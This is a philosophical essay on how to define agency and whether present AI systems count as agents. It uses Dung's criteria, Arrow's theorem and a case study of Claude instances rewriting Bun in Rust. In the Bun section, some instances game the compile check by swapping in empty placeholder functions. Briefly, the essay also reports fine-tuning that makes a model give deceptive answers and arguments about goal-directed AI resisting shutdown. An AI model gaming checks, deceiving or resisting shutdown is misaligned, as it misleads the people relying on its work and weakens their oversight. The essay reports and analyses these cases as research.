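An account is determinate if, for most kinds of things, there is a fact about whether they are agents, and ideally a way to find out. Dung thinks researchers can study all five of his dimensions. They can test for goal-directed control using outcome devaluation, and they can infer that a chatbot can't plan very far ahead if it can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, however, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that's right, the dimension on which Dung's other four depend isn't determinate. Dung would disagree, because he thinks goals consist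 of objective patterns in behaviour, even though people need the intentional stance to see them.

The last virtue is informativeness. Dung considers an account uninformative if it gives only yes-or-no verdicts and either excludes everything except humans or includes practically every animal and AI system. He also considers vague accounts uninformative, such as "agents can pursue goals" with no explanation of what that involves. More detail doesn't always help, because a complete log of everything the expense program did would contain more information than any profile but would be useless for comparing the program with a rat. Dung therefore asks for relevant information, but what is relevant depends on who is asking.

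Some of Dung's criteria resemble Carnap's requirements for concepts in general. Faithfulness is close to Carnap's similarity, and determinacy is close to his exactness, with an added demand for evidence. A distinctive role and informativeness cover part of what he meant by fruitfulness, although Carnap was interested in general laws and Dung in detailed comparisons. Origin-neutrality and multiple realizability are new, because they concern agency in particular. Dung's list omits simplicity, a requirement that could count against Dung's five-dimensional account.

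### Whether the list is neutral

Dung openly assumes that artificial agency is conceptually possible. He justifies this by arguing that an account that rules out artificial agents can't describe how AI systems differ in their agency, and so can't explain differences in their behaviour or in how people ought to treat them.

This is a good reason for someone who wants to compare AI systems, but it isn't evidence that AI systems can be agents. A definition of pregnancy that applies only to living things is no worse for failing to distinguish between 3D printers. An enactivist who thinks only living things can act could say the same about agency, and compare programs in other terms, such as how long they run without supervision.

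Few critics of artificial agency need to reject Dung's assumption, which excludes only people who make biological life part of the definition. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't mention life, so someone can accept the assumption, apply those conditions and conclude that no present system meets them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That objection is about how the systems work, and engineers could build systems it doesn't apply to.

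The choice of virtues is a more serious source of bias. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, judges accounts of organisms' agency by two other requirements, causal location and explanatory indispensability. Roughly, an account has to find a place for agency among the causes that science recognises, and show that some explanations need it. The second requirement is stricter than Dung's requirement of a distinctive role, because a concept can be distinctive and useful without being indispensable. A lawyer might add that a definition should make clear who is accountable for a result, which Dung's list doesn't require.

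Dung's list also favours his own account. Accounts score higher on informativeness, as he explains it, when they include degrees and dimensions, so a profile will nearly always do better than a threshold. That doesn't make the list unfair for his purpose, which is comparing animals and machines, but a high score on it doesn't show that an account suits other purposes.

### Evidence of what agency is, or usefulness alone

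Dung leaves open whether the virtues he proposes are evidence that an account is true or only make it useful. The answer depends largely on whether agency is a natural kind, a group whose members share many properties because of a shared underlying feature. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains the metal's density, its melting point and why it doesn't rust. If a definition of gold lets people predict many things about new samples, the best explanation is that the definition has captured something real. Gardeners find the word "weed" useful, but weeds aren't a natural kind, because all they have in common is that they grow where people don't want them.

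If agency were a natural kind, one would expect its features to occur together. They do to some extent in animals. On Dung's account, all animals have at least a minimal degree of goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, and he expects planning ability to increase with general intelligence. A common cause is also plausible, since an animal that never moved without a prompt would usually starve. In AI systems, the same features often occur separately. A computer-controlled opponent in a video game acts without a prompt but may be unable to plan, while a language model without tools can write a long plan but does nothing until someone sends it a message.

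Agency may therefore be a natural kind among animals but not across animals and machines. If so, predictions that work for animals may fail for software. A crow that makes plans almost certainly also looks for food and avoids danger, but the expense program can plan a series of claims without doing anything to keep itself running.

Some of the virtues are poor evidence that a definition is true. People called whales fish for centuries, so a definition can be faithful to ordinary usage and still miss a real division. Agency may not be determinate either, since many real differences have no sharp boundary. Dung says only that an informative account is needed if agency is complex.

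All six virtues are easier to defend as signs that a definition is useful, which is how Carnap would have judged them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes this approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly every intellectual task people can. It argues that no one can say whether a definition captures the essence of intelligence independently of people's interests, and instead judges a definition by whether it suits a stated function.

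The two readings of the virtues lead to different conclusions when definitions conflict. If the virtues are evidence about what agency is, a psychologist and a safety engineer with incompatible definitions can't both be right, though both might still be able to do their work. If the virtues only make a definition useful, each may have the best definition for her own purposes.

### When the virtues conflict

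Faithfulness and origin-neutrality can conflict. Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop is faithful to how engineers talk, but it excludes humans and bacteria because it requires a language model. If we replaced "language model" with "anything", a carpenter who keeps using her tools until a table is finished would also be an AI agent. Faithfulness to biologists' usage would instead favor organisms, which are their standard example of an agent. Dung's rule that departures from usage need proportionate advantages is sensible, but it leaves open how large a departure a given gain in neutrality justifies.

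Determinacy and informativeness often conflict too. Suppose researchers can assign each of Dung's five scores correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The whole profile will be correct about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while a single yes-or-no verdict with the same error rate will be correct 90% of the time. The profile may still be more useful, because a researcher can learn more from four correct scores and one wrong one than from a correct "yes". But anyone who acts on the whole profile, for instance by exempting a system that scores low on everything, has to account for possible errors in all five scores.

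Philosophers of science have studied this problem in choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can agree that a theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful, yet reasonably choose different theories because they weigh these criteria differently. He thought that many procedures for combining the criteria are acceptable and that there is no neutral way to choose among them. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) raises the more worrying possibility that no procedure is acceptable.

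Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. The same can be done with virtues and definitions. Suppose someone ranks three definitions of agency as follows:

| Virtue | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | acting for reasons | goal-directed behaviour | self-maintenance |
| Determinacy | goal-directed behaviour | self-maintenance | acting for reasons |
| Informativeness | self-maintenance | acting for reasons | goal-directed behaviour |

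Acting for reasons beats goal-directed behaviour on two of the three virtues. Goal-directed behaviour beats self-maintenance on two, and self-maintenance beats acting for reasons on two. Majority voting across the virtues therefore produces a cycle and can't rank the three definitions.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. He set four conditions for combining rankings into an overall ranking:

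- The method gives a result whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method meets all four conditions. If those conditions are reasonable requirements for combining virtues, nobody can rank definitions of agency in a reasonable way.

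It isn't obvious that these conditions suit definitions. Some of Okasha's critics reject the first condition for theories, because a criterion such as simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. Criteria for definitions are limited in much the same way. Origin-neutrality, for example, can't favour a definition that requires evolution over an otherwise identical one that doesn't. The fourth condition is also less compelling here. In voting, it prevents one person from deciding everything, which would wrong the other voters. Criteria can't be wronged, so that reason doesn't count against always putting determinacy ahead of informativeness.

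Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories in shared terms, so that people can see whether a theory is excellent by one criterion or merely better than its rivals. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also works with grades. Grades break the circle above if, for example, acting for reasons is only slightly less determinate than the alternatives but far more faithful. But someone has to decide that "good" for determinacy is worth as much as "good" for faithfulness, and it is hard to see how they could without knowing what the definition is for.

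### Four definitions and three users

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* scores rival definitions of artificial general intelligence as candidates for a public standard. It warns that people who want a definition for forecasting or managing risk should weight its criteria differently, and that they can reuse its procedure but not its scores. A similar comparison for agency might involve three users:

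- A comparative psychologist wants to describe how rats, crows and learning programs differ. She can run experiments for years.
- A laboratory has to decide which of several hundred systems need extra safety tests. Its engineers have about an hour for each system, and two engineers should reach the same verdict.
- A researcher on AI welfare wants to know whether any system has interests that matter for its own sake. She relies on philosophical arguments that connect moral status with agency.

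The four candidates are acting for reasons (including the ability to reflect on them), goal-directed behaviour, self-maintenance and Dung's profile. Goal-directed behaviour means that a system finds another way to reach a result when its usual way is blocked. None of the candidates excludes software in advance, so the comparison leaves out the criteria of origin-neutrality and multiple realizability. It also leaves out the distinctive role, on which the candidates differ less clearly.

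The ratings below are illustrative, not measured. Each cell lists ratings for informativeness, determinacy and faithfulness, in that order, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good), followed by a weighted total. The psychologist and the welfare researcher count informativeness twice. The laboratory counts determinacy twice and ignores faithfulness, since it can tell its engineers what the word means.

| Definition | Psychologist | Laboratory | Welfare researcher |
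|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for reasons | 1, 0, 1: total 3 | 1, 0, –: total 1 | 2, 0, 2: total 6 |
| Goal-directed behaviour | 0, 2, 1: total 3 | 1, 2, –: total 5 | 0, 2, 0: total 2 |
| Self-maintenance | 0, 2, 0: total 2 | 0, 2, –: total 4 | 1, 2, 1: total 5 |
| Agency profile | 2, 1, 1: total 6 | 2, 1, –: total 4 | 2, 0, 1: total 5 |

Each user ends up with a different definition. The psychologist prefers the profile because nearly all her animals would pass a test for goal-directed behaviour, so she would learn very little from the result. The laboratory prefers goal-directed behaviour because its engineers can test for it quickly. The welfare researcher prefers acting for reasons, even though she may never be able to establish that a system does so. The profile includes that ability as one dimension, but it counts even a chess engine as an agent, so she couldn't use its sense of "agent"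 in the philosophical arguments she relies on.

The psychologist and the welfare researcher give the criteria the same weights, so they differ only because a definition can be informative about one question and not about another. People therefore have to rate the definitions again for each purpose, as well as deal with Kuhn's problem of weighting.

The laboratory's choice depends on its weights. If it counted informativeness twice and determinacy once, the profile would win by 5 to 4. As with agency profiles, a total can also hide a serious weakness. Under the laboratory's actual weights, self-maintenance ties with the profile at 4 points, although it would probably exempt every system in the building from extra tests. The laboratory could avoid this by rejecting any definition that scores 0 for informativeness before adding up the scores.

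The philosophical dispute also affects the scores in the third column. An enactivist would say that only a being that has to maintain itself can have anything at stake, and would give self-maintenance a 2 for informativeness. Self-maintenance would then total 7 and rank above acting for reasons. Scoring doesn't settle the disagreement, but the welfare researcher can see from it that her choice depends on which side she takes.

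### Working backward from what the concept should explain

The laboratory could also skip the general virtues and ask what properties a concept of goal-directedness needs to serve the laboratory's purpose. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about this method. They started from the argument that very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against us if those goals are even slightly wrong. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* calls this the Misspecified Goal argument.

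adamShimi (2020), in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, began a series of posts on the concept. He at first preferred to work forward, by collecting intuitions about goal-directedness, turning them into a definition, and then checking whether the arguments about risk hold for systems that meet it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, suggested working backward. One looks for a definition that makes the arguments work, and if there isn't one, the arguments are wrong. He worried that testing definitions against intuitions would eliminate some that suit the arguments perfectly well.

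adamShimi objected that working backward led him in a circle. He tried it on the claim that systems with very different final goals will pursue the same subgoals, such as improving themselves, because these help with almost anything. The claim seemed to assume only that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal, and this was the very idea he was trying to define. He also thought it would be extremely hard to show that no suitable definition exists.

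Another participant told him that he was expecting a single fundamental property, whereas goal-directedness is a loose cluster of traits. On this second view, researchers should ask which kinds of thinking lead a system to pursue the dangerous subgoals, and which ways of building systems produce that thinking.

adamShimi later said that he had been wrong to dismiss the backward approach, because the intended uses narrow down the definition after all. If the argument about shared subgoals is to work, a system with little goal-directedness shouldn't have those subgoals, though a highly goal-directed system might lack them too. The definition also has to cover systems that are competent without being perfect, since even AlphaGo didn't always find the best possible move. And it has to leave some systems out, or the category is useless.

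The backward approach is a good way to find candidates, but it can make an argument true by definition. If the laboratory defines a goal-directed system as one that resists being switched off, the claim that goal-directed systems resist being switched off is trivially true and gives no evidence about whether anyone will build one. It would be better to define goal-directedness by a possible cause of the resistance, such as choosing actions by their expected long-term results. The laboratory could then identify systems with that trait and test whether they resist.

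### One concept, several concepts, or none

One response to these conflicts is to keep a single concept and look for the best balance between the criteria. *Active Inference* recommends this. It says that Wooldridge and Jennings offered AI researchers a weak definition of agency and a strong one, which added knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion, and that only the weak one remained in use. It argues that autonomy and goal-directedness can't cover everything people want from a concept of agency, but that very human-like criteria may be too difficult to implement in AI systems, so a satisfying definition would fall somewhere in between.

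A shared concept would let psychologists, engineers and philosophers use each other's results, but a compromise may suit none of them. In the comparison above, the profile has the highest combined total, 15, but is the first choice of only one of the three users. Keeping a single concept makes most sense when its users share a purpose, as when researchers from several fields want to compare the same systems.

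Another response is to use several concepts with separate names. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic agency, the ability to act in the world given some information, from volitional agency, which involves making decisions according to one's own desires. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes a longer series of concepts from Okasha. At one end, an agent is any source of action that is driven from within, and at the other, an agent's activity expresses a prior mental intention. The concepts in between involve norms but no such intention. With separate names, the enactivist and the engineer could agree that the expense program has one kind of agency and lacks another, and then discuss whether the missing kind matters.

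Separate names work only if people keep using them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) introduces "agenticness" for the agent-like attributes of AI systems, and states that it isn't redefining agency in the philosophical sense. Wissuchek and Zschech report that recent work increasingly uses "agentic" instead of "agent" for similar reasons. But these words are so close to "agency" that many readers will draw the same conclusions from them anyway. The zoologists' "piscis" was a safer choice because it had no everyday use.

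The most radical response is to drop the word "agency". DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different*, 2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the reply that bacteria simply have less agency than people. They point out that birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, and that saying those dinosaurs could already fly a little explains nothing about flight. This is a problem for anyone who uses degrees of agency to explain how human agency evolved, but it is less of a problem for Dung, who uses degrees to describe how systems differ.

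We can test whether someone needs the word "agent" by replacing it with what she means by it. The laboratory's rule "test every agent" becomes "test every program that finds another way when someone blocks its usual way", and the engineers can still follow it. The welfare researcher can ask whether beings that reflect on their reasons have interests that matter, which is a longer but clearer question. But the replacement doesn't help someone who shares Strawson's worry and wants to know whether the expense program really acts, because she doesn't yet know what to put in place of the word.

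## Deciding whether a present-day AI system is an agent

Before an employer can apply her chosen definition of agency to the expense program, she has to say what she is judging and what would count as evidence. "The program" could mean the language model, this week's run, or the whole arrangement, including the employee who approves claims. Two people who share a definition can still reach opposite verdicts if they skip these steps.

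### Which entity the verdict is about

There are at least six candidates:

- The model, meaning the trained numbers, which stay the same in every conversation.
- One run, meaning the processing of a single conversation or task.
- The character that the model's replies present, such as a helpful assistant.
- The AI agent, meaning the model together with its harness, tools and memory.
- A group of runs working on the same project.
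- A team of people and machines.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people who chat with a language model are dealing with a quasi-agent. It has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that its behaviour fits certain beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons for rejecting some candidates for what this quasi-agent is. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. He rejects the hardware because a computer in New York may process one message and a computer in Texas the next, and each handles many other conversations at the same time.

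The remaining candidate is the run, but a company's software may switch to a different model partway through a conversation, so a single run may not cover all of it. Chalmers therefore identifies the quasi-agent with the thread, the series of runs that produce a conversation, each continuing from the last.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to stop at the run because of how a language model uses earlier text. For each token, the model stores keys, which work like index entries, and values, which hold information. When it processes a later token, it compares a query with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Later words therefore depend on the results of earlier processing as well as on the earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, predicting the token that follows the first 100 tokens uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these connections.

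Beckmann and Butlin use an experiment to show what the connections can carry. Researchers had Claude continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared and steered the line towards that ending. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not this activity, and might well choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models replaces one mind with another. They see no comparable break when the same model continues on another computer, because it recalculates almost exactly the same numbers.

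This may be right about minds, but AI agents often keep their plans in writing. If the expense program has saved a note to ask for a missing hotel bill on Tuesday, a different model can read the note and ask for the bill. This is a good reason to judge whether a goal persists by looking at the thread or the whole AI agent instead of the run.

The character is also a serious candidate. In another experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of the evaluation questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Later work suggests that such training shifts a model along an internal direction associated with a malicious character. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add that a mind could be either the part of a run in which one character is active or the machinery that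 produces this character in every run of the model.

They also tested how a character persists from one reply to the next. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a long conversation in which its replies had drifted into claims of being conscious. Then they altered the stored keys and values for its earlier replies, without changing the text, and asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "language model" every time, whereas with the original keys and values it had always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine". The experiment is preliminary and covers one fairly small model. A new character needn't mean a new individual. Phineas Gage's personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, but people generally regard him as the same man.

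Which candidate to judge depends on the purpose. A safety engineer who worries that a dangerous tendency will recur should judge the model, because every run uses the same model. An employer who wants to know what filed an expense claim should judge the AI agent, which includes the tools the model needed to reach the expense system. A conclusion about one candidate doesn't automatically apply to the others. For example, a group of runs can pursue a goal that no single run pursues, just as a company can enter a market even though none of its accountants is trying to.

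### Behavioural and architectural evidence

Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* distinguishes whether a system can act at all from which parts of its behaviour are actions. Philosophers have mostly asked the second question, since nobody doubted that healthy adults can act. Wong thinks we have to start with the first for AI systems. Both questions can matter in practice. Even if the expense program is an agent, its server crashing isn't necessarily something it did.

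Wong then distinguishes two approaches to the evidence. In an architectural approach, the observer starts from systems that plainly are agents, asks what internal organisation enables them to act, and looks for the same organisation elsewhere. The standard theory and the enactivists' definition are both architectural, although the observer looks for reasons under the first and self-maintenance under the second. In a behavioural approach, the observer watches what the system does and asks whether it behaves like an agent, or whether its behaviour makes sense only if one ascribes beliefs and goals to it.

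Each approach has a typical error. An architectural approach can exclude a system merely because its structure is unfamiliar, and a behavioural approach can include far too many systems because people see agency very readily. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people ascribed agency even to simple moving geometric shapes. Wong adds that people would withdraw a judgement based on behaviour if they discovered that nothing inside the system could plausibly support it. He concludes that we need evidence of both architecture and behaviour.

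Conversation is especially weak evidence that a language model is an agent. Wong cites a 2024 study in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time. But developers train these models on text by people who had goals and gave reasons. A sentence like "I'll check the policy before I file this" is a likely continuation of many texts, so a model can produce it whether or not anything inside the model keeps track of the policy. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that the better models mimic human language, the more prone people are to see them as human-like, and that words such as "believes" make this worse.

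Agent-like sentences are weak evidence that a system is an agent, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a system is or isn't an agent. If an agent would produce such sentences with a probability of 0.95 and a non-agent trained on human text would do so with a probability of 0.90, they raise the probability of agency only from 50% to 51%. If the observer instead sees the system change its methods when they stop working, which an agent would do with a probability of 0.8 and a non-agent with a probability of 0.2, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on their exact values.

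A model's statements about itself have the same weakness. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to play various roles and asked it about itself. In one role, it said it was a large language model but also an engineer. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. Someone relying on these answers would reach different verdicts about the same trained model.

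None of this shows that a model trained on human text isn't an agent. Developing internal processes that work somewhat like goals may be a good way to predict what people with goals will write. The "rabbit" experiment supports this more directly than any conversation could, because researchers found a state that represented a result in advance and helped bring it about. On Davidson's view, an agent's reason must be among the causes of its behaviour, so this is the right sort of evidence, though it concerns only one word in a rhyme. Goldstein and Levinstein, who defend talk of language models' mental states against several sceptical arguments, concede that the data are "not decisive".

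### The Bun rewrite

A large programming project from May 2026 shows how these distinctions work in practice. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig, and many of its bugs came from memory that it released too early, twice or not at all. The language Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs or prevents them by releasing memory automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. He isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

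Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and had it save the results as a guide. After a trial with three files, he started on all 1,448. About two minutes later, instances of Claude began interfering with each other's work because they were running commands that affected shared files. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid these commands. He then divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 instances assigned to each.

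Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, most of which followed a similar loop. One instance wrote or corrected code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied their suggestions. The reviewing instances received the changes without the reasoning behind them. The first complete translation didn't work at all, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 instances worked through. Later workflows ran Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks, and continued until every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run and merged the code himself.

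The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) provides some outside evidence that the result works. The installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contain the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun is running on a great many computers.

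Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, is much more critical. Andrew Kelley leads the Zig project and has fallen out with Sumner, so he isn't neutral either. He admits he hadn't thought the technology could do this, but he asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many faults in the old code to catch those in a million lines of new code. He also argues that Sumner could have made some of the speed and size improvements without changing languages. These are good objections to the claim that Bun is better because of Rust, but they cast little doubt on the claim that the workflows completed a long and complicated task.

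The failures are at least as informative about agency as the success. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some instances replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but were useless. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem disappeared within a few hours.

This resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues test for, since writing a placeholder now had a different effect. The individual instances that wrote the code may have adapted by changing their methods after rejections. Or they may have carried on as before while the others removed the placeholders, in which case only the loop as a whole adapted. It isn't clear from Sumner's account which happened, so judging a single instance would require looking at the logs.

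Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted". This is a good example of the intentional stance, because the assumption led him to use separate reviewers, which found real bugs. But separate reviewers could also have helped simply because an instance with the writer's reasoning in its context may just continue that reasoning. Their success therefore isn't strong evidence that any instance wanted anything.

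### What each definition implies

The table compares a model that answers one prompt without tools to the group of Claude instances in the Bun project. The group includes the instances' tools and shared files but excludes Sumner.

| What the definition requires | One prompt | Bun workflows | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and acting | yes | yes | both receive input and produce output |
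| Running tools in a loop to achieve a goal | no | yes | only the workflows had tools and a loop |
| Behaviour that a goal helps to predict | hard to tell | yes | the workflows kept changing code until the tests passed |
| Adapting when actions have different effects | untested | probably | the placeholders stopped after reviewers began to reject them |
| Beliefs and desires that cause behaviour | disputed | disputed | people disagree about which internal states count |
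| Reflecting on its reasons as reasons | not shown | not shown | the reviewing instances assessed code, not the project's goals |
| Developing further goals from its own history | no | not shown | the workflows used saved guides, but Sumner set the goals |
| Maintaining itself | no | no | neither would have fallen apart if it had failed |
| Having an impact on what people do | if someone uses the answer | yes | Sumner merged the code and others now run it |
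| Answering to others for what it does | no | no | Kelley directs his objections at Sumner |

Adding tools, shared files and repeated feedback matters most under definitions based on behaviour, because an observer has much more to predict over 11 days of corrections than in a single answer. On Dung's profile, the system would score higher for planning and efficacy. The additions don't affect the enactivists' objection that the system has nothing at stake. They also don't settle whether it has beliefs and desires, because Sumner reports what the instances did and nobody has published an analysis of their internal states during the project.

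Some verdicts would change if the table included Sumner. He is alive, he chose the goals for reasons he can defend, and he is accountable for the result. The team of Sumner and the workflows therefore contains an agent under almost every definition, but it doesn't follow that the workflows are an agent, or that the team is an agent in addition to its members.

### Older verdicts that need another look

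Several published verdicts from 2023 and 2024 relied partly on limits that newer systems don't have. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argued that ChatGPT was only part of a "collaborative agent" that included a human user, because it produced meaningful text only if someone wrote the right prompts, checked the results and corrected them. In the Bun project, the compiler, the tests and other instances of Claude did most of the checking. But Sumner spent much of the 11 days watching the workflows and changing their instructions, so van Lier's conclusion is still plausible for the project as a whole, even though a person no longer has to correct each answer.

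Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argued in 2024 that the chemistry system Coscientist was not an agent because it lost its memory after every experiment and couldn't add to its four modules. Claude, by contrast, saved guides that other instances later used, and it wrote and revised workflows at Sumner's request. Dung's inference that a chatbot can't plan very far ahead if it forgets everything between conversations also doesn't apply to a system that keeps notes. Such systems may still not be agents, but critics need other reasons for saying so.

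Wong's doubts about ChatGPT are also dated. He thought researchers hesitated to call it an agent partly because it did badly on tests of abstract reasoning, notably the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He argued that in people, general abilities rest on more specific ones, so a system that converses well but fails at such puzzles is hard to understand. Later models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have scored far higher on the original version of this test than the ChatGPT models Wong discussed. Their scores remove one reason for doubt but don't show that the models act, and Wong's complaint that nobody really understands how they produce their results still partly holds.

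The argument from self-maintenance, which Barandiaran and Almendros applied to ChatGPT in 2024, doesn't rely on low test scores, so better scores can't refute it.

### Banning the word

Chalmers's 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes" proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, as part of their original disagreement. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably only about the word. They also have to give up close synonyms, or an argument about whether something is an agent will continue as an argument about whether it "really acts".

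Kelley and Sumner's dispute about the new code is partly verbal. Kelley calls the code "unreviewed", while Sumner says that two reviewers checked every line. If they avoided the word "review", they could probably agree that two instances of Claude examined each change and that no person read all of the code. They would still disagree about whether these checks and the tests were enough to make the code safe to use, which depends on how many faults remain.

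The same procedure shows which disputes about agency are only about the word. Van Lier objects that Floridi and Sanders's broad sense of "agent" counts both a person and an earthquake as agents. All three would presumably agree that both change their surroundings and that only the person controls how she does so. If so, they disagree only about how best to use the word, and van Lier's proposal to call the earthquake a cause is a proposal about vocabulary.

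An engineer and an enactivist can likewise agree that the Bun workflows changed files until the tests passed, and that nothing would have happened to the workflows if they had failed. That settles most of their dispute, though they may still disagree about whether anything can matter to a system that doesn't have to maintain itself. That disagreement is real, but watching the workflows for longer won't resolve it.

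Other disagreements remain, and researchers can investigate them. Someone who says that the workflows acted for reasons and someone who denies it may disagree about whether the model contains a state that represents a failing test and helps to cause the correction. If researchers found such a state and the sceptic still refused to call it a belief, the two could ban the word "belief" too and see whether she expects the state to lack some further ability, such as combining with other information. Whether to treat a run or a character as the relevant entity is also partly a factual question, because it depends on whether models have a few distinct, stable characters or characters that shade gradually into one another.

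The test can also fail to give a clear answer. People may be unable to restate a disagreement because they disagree only about the word, or because the concept is so basic that no other words express it. Chalmers allows for such basic concepts. Someone who thinks acting is one of them won't accept that her dispute with the engineer is verbal just because neither can restate it.

People disagree about how much of the Bun rewrite to credit to the workflows and how much to Sumner. Sumner says that one engineer can now do far more than a year ago, which presents Claude as his tool, but he also says that Claude wrote the code. We can avoid the words "tool" and "agent" by asking how far the workflows would have got if nobody had edited their instructions after the first day. Someone could find out by repeating the project on a smaller program, with the same preparation and tests but no engineer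 watching.

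## Whether to call machines agents at all

People can describe the Bun rewrite without the word "agent", so they could stop using the word for machines altogether. Some philosophers recommend this, either because they think machines lack what agency requires or because they fear the word takes attention away from the people in charge. But scientists have often learned something by stretching a concept to cover new cases.

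### Extended concepts in biology and psychology

*Conceptual engineering and conceptual extension in science* (Boucher, 2022) discusses several concepts that researchers have stretched in this way. One is the phenotype, an organism's physical and behavioural characteristics as distinct from its genes. Biologists had counted only the effects of genes inside the organism's own body, but in 1982 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that a beaver's dam belongs to the phenotype just as the beaver's teeth do. The beaver's genes help to cause the dam, and the dam makes those genes likelier to reach the next generation.

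Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar proposal about the mind in 1998. On their view, if a number saved in someone's phone does for her what a memorised number would, the phone is part of her mind. Other researchers have argued that animals inherit more than genes, including bird songs and migration routes.

People can disagree about whether something is an F because they disagree about its properties or because they define F differently. Dawkins placed his dispute over the phenotype in the second group. His opponents knew as much about dams as he did, and he said that his view was "not provably more correct" than the orthodox one. Boucher calls this position conventionalism. A realist would say that at most one of the two definitions of the phenotype can be correct.

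Conventionalism about agency would differ from the claim that the expense program is a borderline case. Someone who calls the program borderline thinks it meets only some of a single set of criteria. A conventionalist thinks the program is clearly an agent on one definition and clearly not on another, and that neither definition is the correct one.

This can sound as if anyone may define a word however they like. Boucher replies with Thomasson's method of starting from a concept's function. Once biologists say they want "phenotype" to help explain how genes spread, the facts about beavers limit what they can sensibly include. The reply raises a problem, because Thomasson thinks scientific concepts should pick out natural kinds. If the wider concept of a phenotype did that better than the old one, it would be objectively better, which Dawkins denied. Boucher accepts that conventionalists can't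 say much about natural kinds. This is less of a problem for agency, which may not be a natural kind across animals and machines.

### What a wider concept of agency would be good for

Boucher's examples come from biology and psychology, but Dawkins's reasons for using a wider concept may also apply to machines. Dawkins thought the wider concept let biologists treat like cases alike and could lead them to hypotheses they would never otherwise have considered. A concept of agency based on goal-directed behaviour has some of the same advantages. It groups a cat that finds a second way into the kitchen with a program that finds a second way to submit a claim, and anyone who only wants to predict what they will do next can ignore that one of them is alive. It also suggests experiments, such as outcome devaluation, that would be unlikely to occur to someone who regarded the program as a calculator.

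Dung's argument that a concept excluding machines can't describe how they differ gives less support to a wider concept, because another concept may do that job. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control a language model has over the program around it:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
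2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and what to put into it.
4. The model determines whether the program takes another step.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

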